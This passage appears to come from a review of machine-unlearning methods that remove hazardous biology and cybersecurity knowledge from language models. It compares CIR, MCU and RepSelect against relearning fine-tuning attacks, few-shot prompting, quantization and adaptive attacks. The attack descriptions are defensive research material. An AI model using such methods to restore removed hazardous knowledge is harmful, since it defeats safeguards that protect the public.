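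The experiments with BARRIER do not show which choice lasts longer. Miksa and colleagues tested the nudity edit against three attacks that search for prompts or prompt embeddings to bring the content back. These succeeded in 37.89, 16.84 and 13.68 per cent of cases, compared with over 90 per cent on the original model. None of them fine-tunes the weights, which reversed changes along the leading components in the measurements of Xiao and colleagues. A direct comparison would use BARRIER to remove hazardous facts from a language model and then run the relearning attack that Xiao and colleagues used.

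## Controlled tests of which components to remove

The leading components have the most variance, move furthest during unlearning and return most easily during an attack. These measurements don't show that editing along the leading components makes unlearning fragile. A high-variance component would move a long way even if the model relearned the facts through other directions. An ablation tests the cause more directly by changing which directions the unlearning can use, keeping the model, text, loss and attack the same, and comparing how much knowledge the attack restores. Any difference must come from the choice of directions or something else that changed with it.

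### Removing equal numbers of directions

Xiao and colleagues compared three subspaces of the same dimension $K$. In each run, they trained Llama-3.1-8B with the MLP-breaking loss and the CIR filter, and removed one of the subspaces from the activations inside the loss. The first subspace contained the mean direction and the $K-1$ leading components, as in MCU. The second contained components $K+1$ to $2K$, and the third contained $K$ random perpendicular directions. $K$ was 32 for cybersecurity and 8 for biology. The first row below shows results for the same method with no subspace removed.

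| Removed from the loss | Cybersecurity: before attack | After attack | Biology: before attack | After attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (CIR only) | 20.2% | 37.2% | 22.1% | 29.7% |
| Mean and leading components | 25.9% | 31.6% | 22.8% | 26.4% |
| Middle components | 19.6% | 36.9% | 22.5% | 29.3% |
| Random directions | 19.9% | 37.6% | 21.6% | 29.7% |

Removing the leading directions left the attacker with the lowest accuracy on both subjects, while removing middle or random directions made almost no difference. General damage to the model does not explain this, because MMLU accuracy differed by at most half a point across the three removals and WikiText loss was the same.

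The random directions are a weak control because, in 4,096 dimensions, 32 of them account for an average of 0.8 per cent of a vector's squared length, so removing them changes the loss very little. The middle components are a stricter test because the activations vary along them. On biology they are components 9 to 16, which would count as leading in most of the measurements described earlier. If removing them has no effect, the benefit on biology must come from the mean and the first seven components.

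The three subspaces have equal dimension but contain different amounts of variance. Removing the leading components takes away much more of each activation. It also changes how strongly different tokens affect the update, because the loss divides by the squared length of what remains. A control that removed enough other directions to match the variance would separate these effects. Only the first subspace includes the mean, so the test also cannot separate the mean's contribution from that of the leading components.

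The evaluation sets are small, with a fifth of the questions in each subject, or about 41 in cybersecurity and 29 in biology. The advantage of removing leading rather than middle components is 5.3 points on cybersecurity, or about two questions, and 2.9 points on biology, or less than one question. Xiao and colleagues report a single value for each condition, without an error range.

They also checked whether MCU changed the model where they intended. With CIR alone, most of the change in the activations was along the earliest components, and adding MCU shifted it towards later ones. This partly answers the concern that weight updates could reintroduce movement along the removed directions. But they measured shares of the total change, so the later components' share would also grow if only the movement along the earliest ones shrank.

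### Starting below chance

Accuracy here is the average probability that the model gives to the correct option. Most of the scores before the attack are below the 25 per cent expected from guessing. A model that consistently avoids the correct option may still have information that identifies it. Unlearning may also have lowered the probability that the model gives to options with some feature that correct answers share, such as their length. Sondej and Yang found that on the cybersecurity questions where an attack raised accuracy, the correct answer was the longest option 52 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent on the other questions.

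In either case, a low starting score inflates the relearning gap, which is accuracy after the attack minus accuracy before it. On cybersecurity, the gap is 17.4 points when the middle components are removed and 5.7 when the leading ones are, a ratio of about 3. But the model without the middle components started at 19.6 per cent, so more than 5 points of its gain only brought it back to chance, which is 25 per cent. After the attack, it scores 11.9 points above chance and the other model scores 6.6 above, a ratio of 1.8. Accuracy after the attack is therefore the better basis for comparison.

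Xiao and colleagues also compared CIR with and without MCU. They saved the model after every epoch of unlearning, attacked each saved version, and chose pairs with nearly equal accuracy before the attack and similar loss on WikiText. On cybersecurity, the attack raised accuracy from 23.6 to 38.9 per cent without MCU and from 23.9 to 32.6 per cent with it. On biology, accuracy rose from 23.2 to 29.6 per cent without MCU and from 22.8 to 25.4 per cent with it.

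The advantage therefore remains when the starting points match. MCU took more steps to reach them (208 against 96 on cybersecurity and 231 against 154 on biology), so the matched models differ in training length as well as in their directions. There is no matched comparison for the middle and random subspaces.

### Is it the mean or the components?

A second ablation varied the treatment of the mean, with $K$ and the rest of the method unchanged.

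| Removed from the loss | Cybersecurity: before attack | After attack | Biology: before attack | After attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, then centred components | 25.9% | 31.6% | 22.8% | 26.4% |
| Centred components only | 22.3% | 31.7% | 16.6% | 35.4% |
| Leading singular vectors, mean left in | 22.4% | 31.1% | 22.7% | 29.2% |

Xiao and colleagues conclude that explicitly accounting for the mean is critical. The biology results support this, since removing only the centred components left the model more vulnerable than removing nothing (35.4 against 29.7 per cent). On cybersecurity, however, all three versions end within 0.6 points of one another, and removing the mean separately gives the smallest relearning gap only because that model started from a higher score.

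The last row also gives some idea of the noise. If the mean is large, the leading singular vectors of uncentred data should span nearly the same subspace as the mean and the leading centred components together. The two versions still differ by 2.8 points on biology, about as much as leading and middle components differed in the rank-matched test. One of these differences may be real, but a single run of each isn't enough to tell which.

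Projecting out only the mean direction is not sufficient either, since CIR performed poorly when Sondej and Yang tried it. In their searches, removing the first few activation components was crucial.

### How many components to remove

With the mean always included, Xiao and colleagues varied the total number of removed directions.

| Directions removed ($K$) | Cybersecurity after attack | Biology after attack |
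|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32.4% | 36.7% |
| 4 | 33.3% | 24.3% |
| 8 | 32.3% | 26.4% |
| 16 | 31.3% | 25.0% |
| 32 | 31.6% | 24.2% |

On cybersecurity, removing the mean and a single component gives most of the improvement over the 37.2 per cent reached without MCU. On biology, removing the same two directions makes the result 7 points worse than removing nothing, and the benefit appears only at $K=4$. The paper does not explain this reversal. From $K=4$ upwards, the biology scores are all within about 2 points of chance, so it is hard to distinguish one setting from another.

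CIR was already removing dozens of components from the activations and output gradients in every run, so these results do not show that removing two or four directions is enough by itself. Without CIR, adding MCU lowered accuracy after the attack by at most 3.8 points on the two WMDP subjects.

CIR performed about equally well with 12 to 48 components in searches that used the cybersecurity questions and measured accuracy after an attack. Sondej and Yang left out retain training, so it could not repair or hide the damage. They also applied the Circuit Breakers loss with and without CIR in five ranges of layers. CIR lowered accuracy after the attack from 57.2 to 43.7 per cent in layers 6 to 12, and by 3.6 to 5.6 points in the other ranges. Filtering the update helped in all five ranges, but they did not test removing an equal number of other directions as a control.

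RepSelect needs more components than CIR. Using directions from the forget set, Sondej and colleagues found that damping more components, up to 128, consistently improved the result after an attack. Between 128 and 1,024, the number made little difference. For a gate projection in Llama-3.1-8B, 1,024 is a quarter of the input directions. The difference from CIR is partly due to how components are counted, because RepSelect's count includes weak components that it barely damps.

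Lengthening the list also damps the strongest directions more, so the sweep changes both the number of directions and the strength of the damping. Varying the number while damping every direction by the same fixed factor would show which change produces the gain up to 128 directions.

### Confining the edit to one band

Sondej and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, in which the update could use only one band of components. If the forget gradient is $G=\sum_i s_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}$, keeping only components $a$ to $b$ on both the input and the output side leaves

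$$G_{a:b} = \sum_{i=a}^{b} s_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}$$

The tests measured the answer probability after unlearning and its highest value during a relearning attack. Lower-variance bands generally produced more forgetting before the attack and less recovery during it.

This result bears on the earlier disagreement over selectivity. The variance shares in layer 10 suggested that, for a given disturbance of harmless text, edits along the leading components change the outputs on hazardous text most. If larger output changes meant more forgetting, edits in the high-variance bands should have caused more forgetting. Using WikiText to set the disruption budget should have increased their advantage, because WikiText varied even less along the leading components than the matched retain text did on the two models where Sondej and colleagues measured it. Edits in those bands instead caused less forgetting,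 which suggests that much of the change along the leading components does not remove the facts.

The bands differ in size as well as in variance. The last band keeps every component after the 1,024th. On the input side of a gate projection in Llama-3.1-8B, that is 3,072 directions, more than any band within the first 1,024 can contain. A wide band lets the edit spread over many directions, and each may disturb harmless text only slightly. Testing bands of equal width would show how much of the effect is due to low variance alone.

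The exception was Qwen3.5-9B on animal abuse, a category of harmful questions and answers in the public BeaverTails dataset. There, removing high-variance bands seemed to cause more forgetting at first, but the forgetting was less robust to the attack. One possible reason is that the harmful tendency, which recurs in every example, is itself a leading component. An evaluation without an attack would have wrongly favoured the high-variance bands. The exception weakens the claim that removing low-variance bands always causes more forgetting, but not the claim that it leads to less recovery.

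### Choosing the source, side and strength

The largest set of ablations varies three choices in RepSelect. The directions can come from the forget set or the retain set. The damping can apply to the activations, the output gradients or both. It can divide by the singular values (linear) or by their squares (quadratic). Sondej and colleagues tested these choices on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite with five forget sets, for 15 combinations in total. The forget sets were the two WMDP subjects, animal abuse, sycophancy and RWKU, a benchmark of knowledge about famous people. For a cleaner comparison, they left out the elicitation step and found the strength of each edit by binary search.

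Without any damping, the method failed to unlearn within the disruption budget. Every kind of damping improved on this except damping only the output gradients along retain directions, which barely helped. That exception is a useful control because it suggests that damping many directions is not enough to make an edit robust.

When the directions come from the forget set, damping the activations or the output gradients multiplies the same singular values of the forget gradient. Damping only the activations therefore gives exactly the same update as damping only the output gradients, and linear damping on both sides gives the same update as quadratic damping on one. As a result, the six forget-set variants produce only three different updates. If the smallest singular value is 1, these updates reduce a singular value of 10 to 1, 0.1 and 0.001.

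Sondej and colleagues state that damping both sides, activations and output gradients, consistently outperforms damping either one. With forget-set directions, damping either side has the same effect, so this comparison can show only that stronger damping helps, not that each side contains something worth filtering. The retain-set variants do test this, because the two sides have different effects there. With quadratic damping, damping both sides beat damping either side alone in 14 of the 15 combinations.

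Whether the forget set or the retain set gives better directions depends on the strength of the damping. Under linear damping, the forget set tends to do better, most clearly on WMDP biology, though the two are comparable on animal abuse. Under quadratic damping on both sides, the retain set gives a lower answer probability after the attack on RWKU, sycophancy and animal abuse for all three models. On RWKU with Qwen3.5-9B, for example, the probability is 23.8 per cent with retain directions and 37.5 per cent with forget directions. On the WMDP subjects, the retain set stays within 0.8 percentage points of the forget set.

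Part of this reversal may come from the strength of the damping. Linear damping on both sides already has a squared effect on the forget gradient in its own basis, so quadratic damping may be too strong, and comparing the sources only at quadratic strength could put the forget set at a disadvantage. But quadratic damping on both sides with retain directions was the best or close to the best of all variants in every combination, so its advantage does not depend on comparison with a poorly tuned alternative. It is also the variant closest to the update derived earlier from retain damage.

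### What the retain result implies for the diagnosis

Sondej and colleagues originally attributed fragile unlearning to the forget set's leading components, which they described as shared with harmless text and easy for an attacker to recover. The retain result supports the claim that these components are shared with harmless text. If an edit should avoid whatever the model needs for other purposes, the retain set measures this more directly than variance on the forget set does.

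The differences between datasets fit this interpretation. Directions common to the forget set are a reasonable guide to shared content only when each fact is rare, as in the WMDP sets. The RWKU forget set has 801 passages about ten people, roughly 80 each. Much of what recurs in those passages is probably the knowledge to be removed, so damping the recurring directions would protect it. The same problem arises with sycophancy and animal abuse. For these datasets, the leading components of the closely matched retain sets should capture the shared wording and subject without the tendency to be removed.

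The results give less support to the part about the attacker. The attacker trains on text that resembles the forget set, so if robustness came mainly from avoiding the attacker's directions, the forget set should usually be more useful for finding those directions. But retain directions gave the lower score in all nine combinations outside WMDP. They may allow more forgetting within the disruption budget, so that less knowledge remains even if the attack restores just as much. All the scores in the grid were measured after the attack, and separating these explanations would also require scores from before it.

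## How well the forgetting survives relearning

A low score right after unlearning is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, recovered much of the hazardous knowledge that RMU and NPO had apparently removed. The three main papers follow the standard set by Deeb and Roger's test, in which an attacker trains the model on one group of facts and the researchers then ask it about another. Earlier methods did badly on this test. Xiao and colleagues report a recovery rate of over 88 per cent in Deeb and Roger's study, and Sondej and Yang describe their robustness as near zero.

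Even with this split, fine-tuning can raise the score without recovering any facts, because it may teach the model the style of the sentences or some general biology. When Xiao and colleagues unlearned the biology facts with gradient ascent and then ran the attack, accuracy rose to 69.0 per cent, above the original model's 64.0. Researchers can measure such side effects by running the same attack on the original model. Sondej and colleagues did this for Llama-3.1-8B on biology, and the answer probability rose only from 16.0 to 16.8 per cent, so the side effects were small there. Xiao and colleagues list no such control.

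The test is also narrower than a real attack. Someone who has documents containing the hazardous facts can train the model on them, and editing the weights cannot stop the model from learning the same text again.

### Disruption budgets and scores

Any method can erase a fact if it damages the model enough. Researchers therefore set a disruption budget, a limit on how much the model's behaviour on ordinary text may change during unlearning, and stop when the model reaches it. The three main papers use different budgets, attacks and scores.

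| | Sondej and Yang | Xiao and colleagues | Sondej and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning stops when | WikiText loss has risen by 0.1% (3% for the baselines) | WikiText loss reaches a limit chosen for each method | KL divergence on WikiText exceeds 0.01 |
| Attacker's share of the WMDP facts | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Length of the attack on WMDP | 100 epochs | 100 epochs | 10 epochs |
| Score | Probability of the correct option | Probability of the correct option | Per-token probability of the answer |
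| Score from guessing | 25% | 25% | No fixed value |

Unlearning can change a model's predictions without changing its average loss. If it makes the correct next word twice as likely in one sentence and half as likely in another, the average loss stays the same, but the KL divergence from the original model rises for both sentences. Sondej and colleagues preferred KL divergence because it was less noisy and rose almost steadily during unlearning. According to Sondej and Yang, Deeb and Roger had allowed the retain loss to rise by 5 per cent, which is 50 times the limit for CIR.

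The choice of budget also affects what a comparison can show. Sondej and colleagues hold every method to the same disruption, and most baselines then forget very little, which leaves an attacker little to restore. Xiao and colleagues instead pick limits at which each method's accuracy falls to about chance before the attack. The unlearned models then have similar scores when the attack begins, but very different amounts of damage. On cybersecurity, NPO had raised the WikiText loss by 58 per cent, while the MLP-breaking loss with CIR had raised it by 0.1 per cent.

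A recall score can't be converted into a multiple-choice score, or vice versa. A model may give each token of the correct answer a probability of only 4 per cent, but give the tokens of the three alternatives even less. It would then do badly on recall and well on a multiple-choice test. This matters for RepSelect because it unlearns with a loss on next-token predictions, and losses of that kind removed recall but not recognition in Sondej and Yang's tests. The main RepSelect results measure only recall.

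### Does disruptive forgetting come back?

Sondej and Yang applied the same attack after each of 50 unlearning runs. The attack usually reversed the forgetting that occurred after the loss on the retain set had risen by 0.1 per cent. It did not raise accuracy above the level the model had reached at that point, so the earlier forgetting lasted.

Their explanation is that unlearning can lower the score by damaging general representations, such as those for viruses or sentence form, which an attacker can then repair by training on any text from the same field, whichever facts it contains. This damage also raises the loss on harmless text. On this view, such disruption is a sign that relearning will easily reverse the forgetting, which would explain why Deeb and Roger found so little robustness with a budget of 5 per cent.

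When Sondej and Yang raised CIR's budget on cybersecurity from 0.1 to 1 per cent, accuracy after the attack hardly fell any further. The probability that the model would generate the harmful answers kept falling, however, so it still had knowledge left to forget.

Sondej and Yang found the 0.1 per cent threshold by trial and error, as the highest at which the pattern held in these runs, and they do not report testing it on new ones. The pattern could also be due to the number of updates rather than the disruption. In early experiments with RepSelect, Sondej and colleagues found that longer runs produced more forgetting before the attack but less robustness after it, and concluded that later updates are less robust than earlier ones.

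Two cybersecurity runs by Xiao and colleagues suggest that disruption alone isn't enough to predict how well forgetting survives relearning. One combined CIR with the RMU loss and raised the WikiText loss by 0.6 per cent. The other combined CIR with the MLP-breaking loss and sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), and raised it by 0.5 per cent. SAM shifts the weights slightly towards relearning before each unlearning step, so that the forgetting has to withstand small changes. The attack took the first model from 28.0 to 50.5 per cent, but the second only from 26.2 to 28.5. Both runs exceeded Sondej and Yang's 0.1 per cent threshold, though that threshold applied to their retain set, not to WikiText.

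The budget sweep for RepSelect is further evidence against a fixed threshold. Sondej and colleagues repeated the biology experiment on Llama-3.1-8B with KL budgets from 0.003 to 0.3, and let each method run for up to 100 epochs so that it would reach its budget. RepSelect's forgetting lasted better when the budget allowed more disruption, with its answer probability after the attack falling from 7.7 per cent at the strictest budget to 0.5 per cent at the loosest. The baselines all stayed above 11.0 per cent, compared with 16.8 per cent for the original model.

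RepSelect also reduced general knowledge. The original model scored 71.3 per cent on MMLU in this sweep. Another table in the same paper gives 64.0 for the same model, so the values are comparable only within the sweep. RepSelect scored between 68.7 and 70.4 per cent at budgets up to 0.03, then fell to 61.4 at 0.1 and 49.4 at 0.3. The baselines stayed near the original score even at the loosest budget, so equal KL divergence on WikiText did not mean equal damage. At 0.3, some of the lasting effect may be general damage that ten epochs of fine-tuning did not repair, like the irreversible collapse that Xu and colleagues saw at high learning rates. This explanation is less convincing for budgets up to 0.03, where MMLU hardly changed.

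Sondej and Yang's rule may therefore describe CIR and the losses they used more than unlearning in general. The two results also come from different subjects, scores and measures of disruption. A fair test would run CIR and RepSelect through one sweep with the same attack.

### CIR and MCU after the attack

Sondej and Yang report that CIR reduced post-attack accuracy 80 times as much as the best baseline on biology and 30 times as much on cybersecurity, while the baselines had 30 times its disruption budget. These ratios depend mostly on how much the baseline lowered accuracy. For example, if CIR lowers accuracy by 40 points, the ratio is 80 when the baseline lowers it by half a point, but 40 when the baseline lowers it by one point. The comparison included only two baselines, GradDiff and Circuit Breakers. Under CIR's disruption budget of 0.1 per cent, no baseline lowered accuracy by more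 than one point.

Training on retain text contributed a good deal to CIR's result. Without it, and with the same budget, accuracy after the attack was 51 per cent on biology and 41 per cent on cybersecurity. That biology score is far above chance, whereas Sondej and Yang call the full method's robustness on biology near ideal. The retain loss presumably reduces disruption, so unlearning can run longer before it reaches the limit. Filtering out the principal components was not enough to do this by itself.

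Xiao and colleagues reran CIR as a baseline for their own method, which provides an outside test. They used Sondej and Yang's question filter, loss and stopping rule, so the rerun tests the result more than the experimental design. The table gives the accuracies they measured after the attack.

| Method | Rise in WikiText loss (cyber / bio) | Cybersecurity | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no attack | – | 57.6% | 64.0% |
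| Gradient ascent | 50% / 53% | 57.0% | 69.0% |
| NPO | 58% / 42% | 57.1% | 66.7% |
| RMU | 21% / 30% | 54.6% | 49.8% |
| RMU + CIR | 0.6% / 1.0% | 50.5% | 47.6% |
| MLP-breaking loss | 13% / 36% | 55.8% | 58.8% |
| MLP-breaking loss + CIR | 0.1% / 0.1% | 37.2% | 29.7% |
| MLP-breaking loss + CIR + SAM | 0.5% / 0.2% | 28.5% | 31.4% |
| MLP-breaking loss + CIR + MCU | 0.1% / 0.1% | 31.6% | 26.4% |

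The rerun supports the claim for biology. The original model beat guessing by 39 points, and the attacked CIR model kept 4.7 of them, or 12 per cent. On cybersecurity it kept 12.2 of 32.6 points, or 37 per cent. This is substantially better than the same loss without CIR, but far from complete removal. With CIR, two other models, Gemma2-9B and Qwen3-8B, gave similar results, scoring between 30.3 and 41.7 per cent on the two subjects after the attack.

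CIR helped RMU much less. It did little damage to the model, whose loss on WikiText rose by at most 1 per cent, but accuracy after the attack fell by only 4.1 points on cybersecurity and 2.2 on biology. Filtering the leading components out of an update therefore does not make every unlearning loss robust. It works with the MLP-breaking loss, and neither achieves much robustness without the other.

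MCU adds little without CIR. It lowered the score after the attack by only 0.7 to 3.8 points on the two WMDP subjects, though it helped more on Years, a set of twentieth-century events and their dates from Deeb and Roger, where RMU scored 54.9 per cent with MCU and 64.3 per cent without it. When added to CIR, MCU lowered the WMDP scores by a further 3.3 to 8.1 points. This suggests that avoiding the leading components of the activations is not the main source of robustness, since MCU should then have helped more when nothing else was filtering the update.

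SAM can also make forgetting last, although it does not use principal components. Added to CIR and the MLP-breaking loss, it gave the best cybersecurity result of all the runs that Xiao and colleagues list for Llama-3.1-8B, but a worse result than MCU on biology and on Years. Without CIR, it lowered the result for the MLP-breaking loss to 48.5 per cent on biology, compared with 57.5 per cent for MCU. Sondej and colleagues, however, found no benefit from combining SAM with NPO. In their biology test, the answer probability after the attack was 15.6 per cent with SAM and 14.8 per cent without it. SAM's effect therefore also depends on the loss it is combined with.

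### RepSelect on three models and five datasets

RepSelect has the widest set of relearning tests. Sondej and colleagues compared their method with five baselines (GradDiff, NPO, SimNPO, RMU and UNDIAL) on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, using five forget sets for each model. For every combination, they searched over 30 settings, attacked each resulting model and reported the mean of the ten best results. After the attack, the drop in answer probability was 4 to 40 times as large with RepSelect as with the best baseline, with a median of 10 times.

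For example, with Llama on biology, the original model scored 16.8 per cent after the attack, NPO 14.8 and RepSelect 3.8, so RepSelect's drop of 13 points is 6.5 times NPO's drop of 2 points. The baselines had barely unlearned anything within the budget, so the grid is stronger evidence that RepSelect can remove knowledge with little disruption than that an attacker can't restore it. RepSelect's own curve is better evidence that the knowledge is hard to restore, because its score was 2.0 per cent before the attack and fine-tuning raised it by less than 2 points.

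The search picked settings by the same scores that the grid reports, which inflates every method's results and could favour a method whose results vary a lot from trial to trial. Sondej and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using the median trial instead of the ten best. In most combinations the baselines then showed almost no unlearning, and RepSelect kept most of its lead. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by at most half a point on the three models, whether they had unlearned biology or animal abuse.

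Measuring answer probability involves giving the model the correct beginning of the answer and checking only one exact wording, which limits its use as a measure of danger. Sondej and colleagues also had the attacked Llama model generate 32 tokens in reply to each of the 95 biology questions. They scored the replies by ROUGE-1 recall, the share of words in the reference answer that occur in the reply. The original model scored 28.3 per cent, NPO 25.2 and RepSelect 16.9. Before any attack, RepSelect scored 30.8 per cent on harmless biology text, compared with 31.3 for the original model.

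The word-overlap score confirms the ranking but shows a smaller effect, a relative fall of 40 per cent compared with 77 per cent for answer probability. A wrong reply can share words with the right one, for example by repeating terms from the question, so a model that knows nothing would still score above zero. Without that baseline, it is unclear whether the remaining 16.9 per cent reflects knowledge or chance overlap.

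### Why animal abuse is harder

Two of the five forget sets, Animal Abuse and sycophancy, concern tendencies. On Animal Abuse, RepSelect reduced the answer probability after the attack by only about 13 per cent relative to the original model. The table gives values for two models and two forget sets, and its last column shows the original model's score without an attack.

| Model and forget set | RepSelect, before attack | RepSelect, after fine-tuning | Original model, no attack |
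|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, biology | 1.7% | 3.3% | 16.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, biology | 2.3% | 3.4% | 6.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Animal Abuse | 12.8% | 17.8% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, Animal Abuse | 9.0% | 18.3% | 12.8% |

Sondej and colleagues give slightly different biology values for Llama elsewhere, including the 3.8 per cent in the grid. After fine-tuning, both models that had unlearned animal abuse gave the harmful replies a higher probability than the original models did before any attack. RepSelect still comes out ahead in the grid because the same fine-tuning also makes the original model more likely to give harmful replies. The baselines did no better. Several matched RepSelect before the attack, but one epoch of fine-tuning almost completely reversed their forgetting.

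Sondej and colleagues argue that a reduction of 13 per cent is larger than it sounds. The score is a per-token average, so the probability of a 50-token reply falls to $0.87^{50}$, or about 0.1 per cent, of its original value. This is correct, but it applies to one exact reply. A model with a per-token probability of 20 per cent would almost never produce a particular 50-token text anyway, and a user who wants harmful advice will accept many different wordings. Judging the content of freely written replies would be a better test, and the ROUGE-1 measurement covers only biology.

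More forget data does not solve the problem. In a separate test without the elicitation step, 10 examples produced more than half of the largest effect on Animal Abuse, and using more than 90 brought no further improvement. Elicitation does help with this kind of target. Omitting it reduced the gain on Animal Abuse, sycophancy and the facts about famous people by between 14 and 66 per cent. The main grid also uses directions from the forget set, and the later variant with retain-set directions did better on this dataset.

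Part of the weakness may lie in the test. Retraining on some facts and testing on others separates recovery from new learning, but a tendency cannot be split this way, because every example of a cruel answer teaches the behaviour that the evaluation measures. A high score after the attack could mean either that the tendency had remained in the weights or that 371 examples were enough to teach it again. Both are equally bad for a developer, but the ambiguity makes the result weaker evidence about where the edit went wrong.

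### Prompts, compression and harmless training

People who can't change the weights may still put examples of the unwanted behaviour into the prompt. Sondej and colleagues tested this few-shot attack with 5 and 10 examples on Llama and Qwen. On biology with Llama, 5 examples raised NPO's score from 13.9 per cent to 51.1, close to the original model's 51.7, so the prompt undid NPO's unlearning almost completely. RepSelect scored 0.1 per cent in the same test. On Animal Abuse, RepSelect scored 1.3 per cent on Llama and 0.0 on Qwen, but some baselines also did well, such as GradDiff with 2.0 per cent on Llama and RMU with 0.9 on Qwen.

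Sondej and colleagues used different models for the few-shot and fine-tuning tests. They ran a separate search for settings that resist few-shot prompts, and the resulting Llama model scored 0.0 per cent on Animal Abuse before any attack, compared with 12.8 per cent for the model whose settings were chosen to resist fine-tuning. They do not report how any one model does under both attacks. It is also unclear what the biology score measures, since they describe it as multiple-choice accuracy in one place and answer probability in another. If it is accuracy over four options, a score near zero is far below the 25 per cent expected from guessing, and the model may have lost the answer format or learned to avoid the correct option.

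Unlearned knowledge might also return by accident. Many users quantize models, which means storing the weights with fewer bits to save memory, and earlier work found that this can bring the knowledge back. Users also fine-tune models for harmless purposes. Sondej and colleagues tested both on Llama with the biology facts, using 282 harmless documents for the fine-tuning.

| Treatment | Original | NPO | RepSelect |
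|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 13.7% | 2.0% |
| 4-bit quantization | 14.7% | 14.0% | 1.9% |
| 8-bit quantization | 16.2% | 13.8% | 2.0% |
| Fine-tuning on biology web text | 16.6% | 14.2% | 2.1% |
| Fine-tuning on WikiText | 16.3% | 13.7% | 2.0% |

RepSelect gained at most 0.1 points from any of these. This is reassuring for ordinary use, though the test covers only a small amount of training. The comparison with NPO is less informative because NPO had forgotten only 2.3 points and so had little to regain.

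Sondej and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows how RepSelect works, and this adaptive attack recovered less than ordinary fine-tuning did. It is a weak test of RepSelect, however, because it changed no model's score by more than 1.9 points, including the original model's and those of baselines whose forgetting ordinary fine-tuning easily reverses, such as NPO on Animal Abuse. Xiao and colleagues tried a different adaptive attack, which assumes access to the original model. It returned the gradient-ascent models to about their original accuracy, while models with CIR and MCU stayed below 29 per cent on both WMDP subjects.

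### Scale and outside testing

All of these experiments remove a few hundred facts or examples at a time. Sondej and Yang estimate that real protection in biology and cybersecurity would require removing orders of magnitude more facts, and note that existing collections of hazardous text consist mostly of harmless sentences. A larger forget set would also leave less of the KL budget for each fact. For small edits, the KL divergence grows with the square of the change in the weights, and the divergences from unrelated edits add up. With 100 times as many facts and the same total budget, the edit for each fact would have to be a tenth of the size. Overlap between the facts could raise or lower this estimate, and the published tests use too few facts to check it.

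The models are small, with at most 15.7 billion weights. Sondej and colleagues ran the fine-tuning attack on all 15 combinations of model and dataset, but they ran the few-shot and adaptive attacks on only four, and quantization and harmless fine-tuning on only one.

Most of the figures come from the people who designed the methods. The main check by another team is Xiao and colleagues' rerun of CIR on three models. The most useful outside test of RepSelect would apply the stronger of the two adaptive attacks, already used against CIR and MCU, and measure multiple-choice accuracy as well as answer probability.
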